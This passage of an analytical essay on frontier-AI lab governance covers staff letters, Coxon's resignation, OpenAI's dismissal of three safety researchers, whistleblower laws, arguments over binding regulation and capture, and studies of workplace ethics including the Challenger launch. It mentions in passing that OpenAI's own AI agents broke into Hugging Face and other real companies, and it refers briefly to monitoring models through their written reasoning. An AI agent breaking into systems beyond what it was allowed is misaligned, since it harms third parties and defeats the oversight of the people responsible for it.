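OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and that it would keep engaging with governments and civil society. It had dropped its harshest exit terms before the letter appeared. The clearest later gains came from outside the labs, when California wrote anonymous reporting channels and protection against retaliation into law in 2025. The letter deserves only part of the credit, since an expert group working for the state's governor had also recommended protecting whistleblowers.

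A lab can also respond to employees' criticism by breaking up their team. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern at the time of the 2024 letter in which idealistic employees speak out and the company disbands their team, while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. OpenAI had recently disbanded its "superalignment" team, and it dissolved its Preparedness team in much the same way in August 2026. A reorganisation can have ordinary business reasons, but it still scatters the people who together would have noticed a problem.

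By July 2026 many more employees were willing to speak, and their employers were willing to join them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories from OpenAI, and they credit one of their own, Jasmine Wang, with coining the term "pacing". Two months later Amodei used the word in the title of his essay, which suggests that staff can at least influence how their leaders talk about the problem.

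OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording. The text was easy for a lab to accept because the signatories asked the government to act and did not ask their employers to delay anything. They also wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. More than a thousand insiders, many of them presumably well-intentioned, therefore endorsed a version of the structural argument. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government gets involved.

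### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself, and said that executives expressed fear in private but toned down their language for the press. He thought private companies should not decide whether to build such systems, and that a remedy might require a step as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reproduces his explanation that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but continue because they "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

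Coxon gave up money to leave. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race ends up cutting corners or skipping steps in its oversight. His warning is mainly a prediction about what competition will do to a lab whose staff already take the danger seriously.

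Coxon's colleagues mostly agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger agreed about the danger and conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. In its official statement, the company said it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. A few days later, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

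They disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei's September essay ruled out halting training or technical progress. Four days after the resignation, Anthropic promised access for embedded evaluators, and it later began to provide it, so paddo is too harsh in concluding that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". But the resignation may have had little to do with that promise. In the essay, Amodei gave two other reasons for acting, which were AI's growing ability to build better AI and the Hugging Face break-in. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that even before the essay, Anthropic had said it was taking action to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. At most, Coxon probably sped up a decision that Anthropic was already going to make.

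His effect outside the lab was much larger. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) found that they drew a broader response from American lawmakers than earlier warnings from lab staff had. paddo thinks the colleagues who backed him up made the difference, since earlier researchers had resigned with much the same message and attracted far less attention. The timing must have helped too, because by September the public had already read about AI agents breaking into real companies.

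### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn did different kinds of safety work. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the break-in. Mikita Balesni worked on keeping models monitorable, so that people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

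When the news broke on 1 October, OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. A week later, after they published their letter, it said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. It told the press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported. OpenAI also said that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific violations or connect them with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

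The three describe their cases differently:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, in speech and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while the work was going on.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says that he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
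- **Wang** says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, and reported it within minutes.

Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking information for a press article about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor. They write that the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

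The two accounts agree on more than their tone suggests. Wang accepts that she opened the email, and Korbak accepts that he was in close contact with METR. They disagree largely about what OpenAI's rules allowed at the time, and outsiders cannot settle that without seeing the rules and the findings of the company's investigation. OpenAI may have sound legal reasons for keeping details of a dismissal private, so its silence is weak evidence for the researchers' version.

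On either account, the case shows a weakness in relying on people's values. When an investigation has no precedent, the people doing it have to use their own judgement a great deal, and their employer can later decide they were wrong. The researchers could work with METR and other labs only as long as OpenAI trusted them to.

OpenAI announced no improvement in its safety behaviour in response to the researchers' letter. It denied that it was retreating from its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers fear that the remaining staff will stop raising concerns or talking to outside experts. If they are right, the damage will be hard to see from outside because it consists of warnings that staff don't give.

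### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower law depends on employees' personal values. It reduces what they stand to lose by reporting a danger, so it can change a lab's behaviour only if some of them already want to report one. Where many do, the law can bring out information that no regulator would have known to ask for.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first American state law written specifically for frontier AI. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, the law bars employers from retaliating against staff who report catastrophic risks, and requires employers to tell staff about their rights and maintain an anonymous reporting channel. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring about 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage.

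The statute's protection is narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, the events a lab must report to the state. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of this kind, or that the lab has broken SB 53. They can report their concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee is dismissed and shows in court that the report contributed to the dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

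SB 53 therefore does not protect posts like Coxon's. He told the public, which is not on the list, and a pretraining researcher may not count as a covered employee. An older law protects Californian employees in any job when they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

European law covers more people. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and people who have already left. They can report a breach of EU law inside the company or directly to a public authority. They can also go public if nobody takes proper action on the report in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. An employer that dismisses someone after a protected report must prove that it had another, justified reason. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends this protection to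 reports of breaches of the Act. The person reporting still needs reasonable grounds to think that the information concerns a breach, so a report about a reckless decision that breaks no rule may not be protected.

In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill that gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the Senate sent it to committee. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security vulnerability, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security. They could report to federal officials, Congress or their own managers. Someone who won a case could get their job back and receive double their lost pay, and employment contracts could not waive these rights. If Congress does not pass the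 bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

None of these laws plainly covers the dismissals at OpenAI. Korbak says he lost his job over his contact with METR, a non-profit that is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Balesni was negotiating with other companies. He also dealt with board members and executives, and those conversations could count if he warned them of a specific danger, but the letter describes no such warning. Wang's account concerns an email, not a report. The EU directive would require a suspected breach of EU law, which the three do not allege. If one of them had separately reported a catastrophic risk to a manager, SB 53 might apply, and OpenAI would have to defend its reasons in court.

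The 2024 letter called for a culture in which staff can criticise openly, which is broader than any of this. Much of the three researchers' work was ordinary conversation with outside experts, long before anyone had a violation to report. A legislature could extend protection to such conversations when they are with approved evaluators, but it would have to let labs keep some secrets, including ones that would help an attacker.

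### What happens when the careful people leave

Coxon and Hubinger both believe their industry may kill everyone, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. An old objection to resigning on principle is that the employer hires someone less worried, so the lab becomes a little more reckless and the person who left loses all influence over it.

The objection can hold even if the lab does not seek out reckless recruits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of a lab's 100 researchers are especially cautious. Each year a quarter of the cautious ones leave, compared with 5% of the rest, and 30% of recruits are cautious. The number of cautious researchers falls to 34 after one year and 29 after two, and eventually settles at about 8. If both groups left at the same rate, it would settle at 30. The difference comes entirely from who leaves, so an outsider who looked only at the lab's hiring would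 miss it.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its most forceful critics. But he also argued that managers listen to critics partly because they might leave. A researcher who would stay whatever happened therefore has little bargaining power, particularly if everyone knows it.

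A departure can do good in other ways. A lab may need months to replace a rare specialist, and may find it harder to recruit if the reason for the departure becomes known. Someone who has left can also speak more freely, as Coxon did, although his case suggests that a public warning works best when people still inside the lab support it. Leaving and staying may therefore complement each other, and his resignation would probably have achieved less if every researcher who shared his fears had already left.

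Whole labs use the replacement argument too. They reason that stopping would leave the frontier to whoever worries least about the danger. Stanciuc calls this a trap. The argument may be correct in a particular case, but a lab can use it to excuse almost anything, since it can nearly always point to a rival that seems worse. The argument restrains a lab only if the people who rely on it say beforehand what would make them stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he leaves that judgement to the company.

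## The case for binding public rules and the case for a light touch

Many people who want safer AI think no company should be left to make a judgement like that. They want legislators to decide which precautions every lab must take and public authorities to check that the labs take them. Their opponents want public rules to stay few and modest.

The draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to satisfy both sides. It would impose national duties on AI developers and override state laws for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complains that the plan does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Industry, civil society and labour groups have all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

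### The case for binding rules

The first argument for binding rules is that a lab's work can harm people who never agreed to the risk and may not know about it. Carson (2026), who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, points out in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* that the most dangerous models are the ones labs are still training and testing internally. Lack of consent is a good reason to give the public a say in how much risk a lab may take, but it doesn't determine how much is acceptable. Drivers also endanger strangers without their consent, and the law requires licences and sets speed limits instead of banning cars.

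Supporters of binding rules also argue that competition stops each lab from taking enough care on its own. More than 1,100 lab employees said the same about their industry in July. Carson welcomes the promise by Amodei and Altman to give outside evaluators access, but questions whether oversight of such powerful systems should depend on voluntary commitments. He wants the law to require labs to report serious incidents during internal training and testing, as airlines and banks must report theirs.

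A law can help because it binds every lab at once. The five teams in the 2013 race model each settled on a safety level of 0.4. If a law forbade any level below 0.8, every team would still want to cut its precautions, so all five would settle at exactly 0.8. The chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%, and each team's expected payoff would double, from 0.08 to 0.16. Even a completely selfish team would therefore support the law if it also bound the other four. In reality, officials would have to measure safety, which is much harder than in the model, and the law would have to reach every serious competitor, including those in China.

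OpenAI publicly asked for such a law on 9 September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. He wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He acknowledged that frontier labs largely set their own rules for managing risks, and called for democratically accountable standards and independent verification instead. The duties would apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", not to start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. He wants the states to keep legislating until Congress acts. He endorsed four more Californian bills, admitted that OpenAI had not supported some of them before, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

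### The case for a light touch

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues against writing new laws for new technologies. He starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that useful knowledge is scattered among countless people and much of it is never put into words, so no central authority can collect it. To regulate self-driving cars well, for example, legislators would need to know how the sensors work, how much risk each person will accept, and how local roads and weather differ. Even after a century of studying moderate drinking, researchers still disagree about whether it is bad for us. Dickinson therefore sees little hope of writing wise laws about generative AI now.

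This is a good argument against laws that tell labs how to train their models, but a weaker one against a duty to report accidents, because officials can learn from a report without knowing the best way to train a model. Hayek also relied on prices to bring scattered knowledge together, but the prices OpenAI paid for its tests did not include the harm to Hugging Face.

Dickinson also argues that laws written for one technology become outdated and are hard to repeal. This could happen with American bills on frontier AI, which often define the models they cover by the computing power used in training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that by mid-2025, developers were getting much of their progress from computing power used while a model works on an answer, and that training a model of a given ability took less computing power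 than before. A fixed threshold would therefore miss a growing number of capable models. The report recommends letting officials revise such thresholds or replace the measure altogether. But Dickinson warns that rule-making has become so slow and legally risky that agencies often avoid it and rely on guidance and informal enforcement, which are less transparent.

Governments can also act abruptly without a new law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Trump administration responded after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The administration considered requiring a review before the release of such models but settled on a voluntary scheme in June 2026. That same month, it used an export control directive to block everyone who was not a US citizen from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model,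 Fable. A lab might find a statute easier to plan for than sudden orders like this.

Compliance costs are another objection. In its assessment of its 2018 privacy law, California expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of these costs. As a hypothetical example, an annual audit costing $5 million would take 0.025% of the revenue of a lab earning $20 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one earning $50 million. Exempting smaller developers, as Lehane proposes, avoids most of this problem but gives firms just below the threshold a reason to stay there.

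Dickinson would rather leave most problems to the general law of negligence, contract, fraud and consumer protection, which applies whatever tool somebody uses. Bommasani and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when problems are left to the courts. In 1988 a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-spreading program that compromised 5–10% of all computers on the internet within a day. A court convicted him, but the security flaws remained and became harder to remove as the network grew. Even the punishment required more than general law, since prosecutors relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which was written for computers.

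The White House objects most to state laws. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump argued that they create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which is especially hard on start-ups. He wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The patchwork argument supports a single set of rules, whether strict or light. The state laws on frontier AI are also less of a patchwork than the order suggests. CSIS found that all the state bills it compared require labs to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce their models' risks. The details still differ, including the deadlines for reporting incidents.

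### The evidence dilemma

Both sides face an "evidence dilemma", a term used in the International AI Safety Report by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless or harmful, yet be hard to remove. Waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected if capabilities suddenly improve. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues wrote that AI models could not independently complete programming or research projects lasting several days. Fifteen months later, Lehane reported that agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers that long. A law written for the models of 2025 would soon have been out of date, but legislators who waited would have had little time to prepare.

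Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law costs society 10 and prevents a loss of 100 if a danger is real. The law is worth passing if the chance of the danger is above 10%, so an official who puts the chance at 5% will oppose it and one who puts it at 20% will support it. Now add the option of a disclosure law that costs 1 and shows whether the danger is real in time to pass the strict law if it is. Both officials should support the disclosure law, because its expected cost is 1.5 for the first and 3 for the second, compared with 5 and 20 for doing nothing and 10 for passing the strict law at once.

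The two officials no longer agree if the evidence might come too late. If a real danger has an even chance of striking before the evidence arrives, the expected cost of the disclosure law rises to 3.75 for the first official and 12 for the second. The second official, who is more worried, would then rather pass the strict law immediately, at a cost of 10. So people can agree that more evidence would be useful but disagree about whether to wait for it.

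The California report takes a middle course, which it calls "trust but verify". The state would rely on the labs' expertise, because they know the most about their models, but would also require them to publish information and have independent reviewers check their claims. The report draws on the history of tobacco, in which companies publicly stressed uncertainty while their own research confirmed the harm, though it doesn't suggest that AI labs have the same motives. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also warns that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and argues that AI rules should aim first to produce that evidence.

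California's SB 53 partly follows this plan. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law lets labs design their own methods of managing risk, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those methods, and gives government bodies a role in checking. But verification is limited. Legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed, so a lab only has to disclose whether it used any.

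### Regulatory capture

The lost duty may be a sign of regulatory capture, in which a regulator or rule comes to serve the industry it governs. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. A company tries harder to influence its industry's rules than any single voter does because it has far more at stake. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would also attract pressure from doctors, lawyers, teachers and others whose work AI threatens.

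Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A property developer had threatened to put stronger privacy rules to a public vote, so legislators hurriedly passed their own law. They relied partly on wording and advice from lobbyists, who softened the requirements. Large technology companies could also more easily afford to comply than smaller rivals. But the law still meaningfully expanded people's rights, as Dickinson accepts, so any capture was incomplete.

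*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that people diagnose capture far too readily. It defines captured regulation as regulation repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured*, 2016). Anyone who alleges capture must therefore show what the public interest required, that the rule departed from it, and that the industry deliberately caused this. In an 1892 letter, the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to keep the new federal railway commission because it could be made useful to the companies. Scholars have often treated the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it only shows what Olney expected.

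The evidence on AI is similarly incomplete. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while milder ones that mirrored industry practice became law. New York dropped mandatory outside evaluation after fierce opposition, though Illinois kept it. Lobbying may explain New York's decision, but legislators may also have doubted there were enough competent evaluators.

Companies might capture regulators by overwhelming officials with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of equal length, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. Companies therefore seem unlikely to capture regulators in this way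 through public comments alone. The study did not cover private meetings, which may matter more.

People also move between policy work and the labs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 California report and contributed to the 2026 study of how to carry out its approach, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the 2026 study, has joined OpenAI. Some movement is hard to avoid because few people have the necessary expertise. These moves make influence plausible, but they don't show that Cuéllar or Ball gave biased advice.

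### What a lab wants when it asks for rules

Lehane asks Congress to exempt OpenAI's small competitors and warns against turning safety rules into restrictions on open models, so OpenAI probably isn't mainly seeking protection from those competitors. But its most important rivals are other large labs. Lehane also wants the law to require monitoring for misbehaviour, and OpenAI had just expanded its own. Dickinson would expect this, because large firms often promote their own practices as the standard for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, likewise observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. But a sincere lab would also adopt the precautions it believed in and then recommend them to others.

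Support for a costly duty is better evidence of sincerity. OpenAI backed the Illinois law, whose mandatory audits go beyond what California and New York require. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that this pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode. But the article also says Lehane wants state laws that the industry can live with, and a company of OpenAI's size can handle an audit fairly easily.

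OpenAI's record is less reassuring. In 2023 it wanted the government to license powerful models. By March 2025, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025), the leading AI companies had stopped asking for regulation and were talking about growth and beating China. Lehane now lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, but Stanciuc writes that the company originally opposed it. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, adds that OpenAI's president helps to fund a super PAC, a political committee with no limit on its election spending, that wants federal law to displace state AI laws. OpenAI's changes of position suit the politics of each period. But the latest change also followed a large jump in capabilities and a break-in by the company's own agents, either of which could have been a sincere reason for it.

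The amendments that OpenAI's lobbyists request in private would be better evidence of its motives than its public statements. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. If it asked for stricter duties there, including some it did not yet meet, that would be good evidence that it wanted safety. Requests for weaker duties, or for ones that only its rivals would struggle to meet, would be evidence against this. It would also help to see whether OpenAI still supports a strong bill once the public has forgotten about Hugging Face.

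A rule can be good even if its supporters have selfish motives, since even the selfish teams in the race model benefit from a common minimum of safety. The danger of regulatory capture is not always a reason for fewer rules, because an industry can gain as much from a weak law, or from none, as from one that keeps competitors out. Tobacco companies, for example, lobbied for a mild warning on cigarette packets, and weaker federal regulation then displaced stronger state efforts.

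### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much innovation a society should give up to avoid a small chance of disaster. Much of the rest depends on questions that evidence can help to answer:

- Do labs keep their own safety rules when doing so costs them money or time? If they do, the case for compulsion is weaker.
- Do disclosure laws reveal dangers that the labs would otherwise have kept to themselves? The "trust but verify" approach depends on this.
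- Can outside assessors judge a frontier model well enough to justify making labs hire them?
- Does the prospect of a lawsuit make labs more careful beforehand, or do courts mostly deal with the damage afterwards?
- Do frontier laws drive out smaller developers, even when the law exempts them?
- Can legislators and agencies update a rule as quickly as the models change?

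## Whether personal values hold up under pressure at work

The dispute over public rules depends partly on whether well-meaning people keep their standards when their jobs reward lowering them. Outsiders have had little chance to test this inside AI labs, but psychologists, economists and sociologists have studied it elsewhere for decades.

*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of more than 30 years of research on misconduct at work. It found that misconduct depends on people's traits (the apples), how tempting an issue makes the wrong choice (the cases), and whether the workplace encourages misconduct (the barrels). For example, people who readily manipulate others made worse choices, and people behaved better when the possible harm was large and close to them. Having a code of conduct made no detectable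 difference by itself, but enforcing one did.

Most of these relationships were modest. A correlation of 0.2 between a trait and misconduct would account for only 4% of the variation in how people behave. The meta-analysis also does not show whether people or workplaces matter more, because too few of the earlier studies measured both. Several of the causes predicted behaviour better than they predicted stated intentions, which suggests that some misconduct is impulsive. A survey asking lab staff whether they would halt a dangerous test might therefore be a poor guide to what they would do.

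### Experiments on markets and competition

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, tested whether trading makes people care less about harm to others. They offered people money to let a mouse be killed. The mice were left over from animal experiments and were due to be killed anyway, so refusing the money saved one. Some participants made a single choice alone between €10 and the mouse's life. Others were paired as buyer and seller and had ten rounds to bargain over how to split €20, knowing that a mouse would die if they made a deal. Of the 124 people who chose alone, 46% took the €10. Of the 36 sellers in the two-person market, 72% accepted €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values, but Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the same results support the opposite conclusion.

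The people in the market also had ten chances to give in, while those who chose alone had one. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) separated the effect of the market from the effect of repeated chances in an experiment with 666 students in Zurich. This time, taking the money meant that a charity lost a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table gives the share of people who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

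| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing without a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made no clear difference once both groups played the same number of rounds, but repetition made a large difference. Repetition mattered partly because Bartling and colleagues, like Falk and Szech, classified people by their least moral choice, so a single lapse in ten rounds decided how someone was classified. When they used each person's typical choice instead, the figure for ten rounds fell to about 57% with or without a market, still well above the figure for one round. About 40% of the people who chose ten times without a market named the same price every time, and they were no greedier than those who chose once. The others changed their price between rounds, perhaps because a generous choice in one round made them feel entitled to a selfish one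 in another.

Lab managers also face similar safety decisions repeatedly. If the occasions are independent, someone with a 10% chance of giving in each time has a 65% chance of giving in at least once in ten. However, the students' standards did not fall steadily over the ten rounds, so the experiment is evidence of occasional lapses, not of a lasting decline.

An experiment's result may depend on its design, so Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked many research teams to each design an online test of whether competition affects moral behaviour. *Competition and moral behavior* (2023) reports the results of 45 of these designs, run with 18,123 participants in all. In one, people earned £0.10 for each puzzle they said they had solved, and those in the competition group got another £0.70 if they reported solving more than a randomly chosen rival. In another, groups of 25 people competed at a dull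 task for a £10 prize, and each person then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.144. This effect is very small. About 52% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had competed would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen person who had not.

The average effect is small partly because the effects went in opposite directions in different designs. There was clear evidence that competition made people behave worse in four designs and better in one. The true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly 30% of such designs.

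Huber and colleagues could not explain most of this variation. Three differences between the designs together accounted for only 6.4% of it: whether they measured cheating or generosity, whether bad behaviour helped people win, and whether the winner got money. However, there were too few designs of each type to rule out a real pattern. Competing online against strangers may have weakened the effect, since participants had little reason to care about beating them. But in four designs people dropped out of the two groups at different rates, and without those designs the average effect falls further, to 0.066.

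These results count against the view that competition corrupts people's values, but much less against the view that competition drives the labs' behaviour. In the 2013 race model, teams cut their precautions without any change in their values. The stakes in the online experiments were also mostly pennies, so they are weak evidence of what people would do to protect a fortune or a company.

### Bankers and coin tosses

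In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tested whether a workplace influences the people who already work there. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and asked some about their jobs and the rest about their leisure time. Each employee then tossed a coin ten times, unobserved, and reported the results, knowing that lying could earn them up to $200. The researchers could not tell whether any individual had lied, but an honest group should win about half its tosses.

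Bank employees who had been thinking about leisure reported winning 51.6% of their coin tosses, and those who had been thinking about work reported winning 58.2%, according to Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*. If half the tosses were actually wins, the first group lied about roughly 3% of its losing tosses and the second group lied about roughly 16%. Thinking about work had no such effect on 133 people from other industries. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the culture of some banks tolerates or encourages dishonesty, and that bank employees are not especially dishonest people themselves.

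*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the test with 768 employees of two other banks and found no statistically significant effect. The table gives the average number of wins each group reported and the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

| Bank | Employees | Asked about leisure | Asked about work | Difference |
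|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large international bank (2014) | 128 | 5.16 | 5.82 | 0.37 |
| Asia-Pacific bank | 620 | 5.30 | 5.40 | 0.06 |
| Middle Eastern bank | 148 | 5.49 | 5.69 | 0.11 |

The banks may have had different cultures. The bank in the 2014 study was involved in several prominent legal disputes over its business practices. Rahwan's team approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019). Cohn and his colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct had probably stayed out (Ritter, 2019, *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*).

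The difference between the two banks could also be due to chance. Thinking about work added 0.66 wins at the first bank and 0.10 at the Asia-Pacific one, and the gap between those effects has a standard error of about 0.35, given the published averages and spreads. The 2014 result may be too high, or the effect may exist only in some banks. Researchers studying AI labs would have the same difficulty with access, because the labs most willing to let them in may have the least to hide.

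### The Challenger launch

Coin-toss experiments last a few minutes, but some workplaces shape people's judgement over years. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the two rubber O-rings meant to seal it had stiffened in the cold that morning. Some people at NASA and its contractors already knew about the risk, as Kroll and colleagues point out.

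The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the decision to launch in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find that managers broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Instead she concluded that they largely followed the rules, and that competent engineers and managers had come to accept the fault in stages:

1. In 1977 a test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, although its designers had expected it to close. Some NASA engineers called the design unacceptable. Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, believed it would work, and NASA went ahead.
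2. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned about 1.3 mm off a seal. In tests, a seal that had lost 2.4 mm still held, so engineers treated the damage as an acceptable risk.
3. In December 1982 NASA formally stopped counting the second seal as a reliable backup, but it issued a waiver so that the shuttle could keep flying. Many engineers continued to trust the second seal.
4. In 1984 and 1985 damage became common. Engineers compared each case with earlier ones, judged it to be within the limits they had calculated, and recommended flying again.
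5. In 1985 gas blew past a seal on the coldest launch so far, and on a later flight one seal failed completely and its backup was damaged too. NASA placed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for every flight that followed while Thiokol worked on a new design.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People in an organisation accept a departure from their own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes part of the standard by which they judge the next one. Each step can look reasonable to the people taking it, even if they would have rejected the final result at the start.

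A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger's last flight. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the record was very weak evidence for the managers' estimate over the engineers'.

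On the evening before the launch, the forecast was much colder than for any earlier flight. In a conference call, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged their evidence, pointing out that seals had also been damaged on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Thiokol's managers then talked privately. One senior executive, Jerald Mason, told the vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had supported the engineers until then, joined the other managers in recommending the launch.

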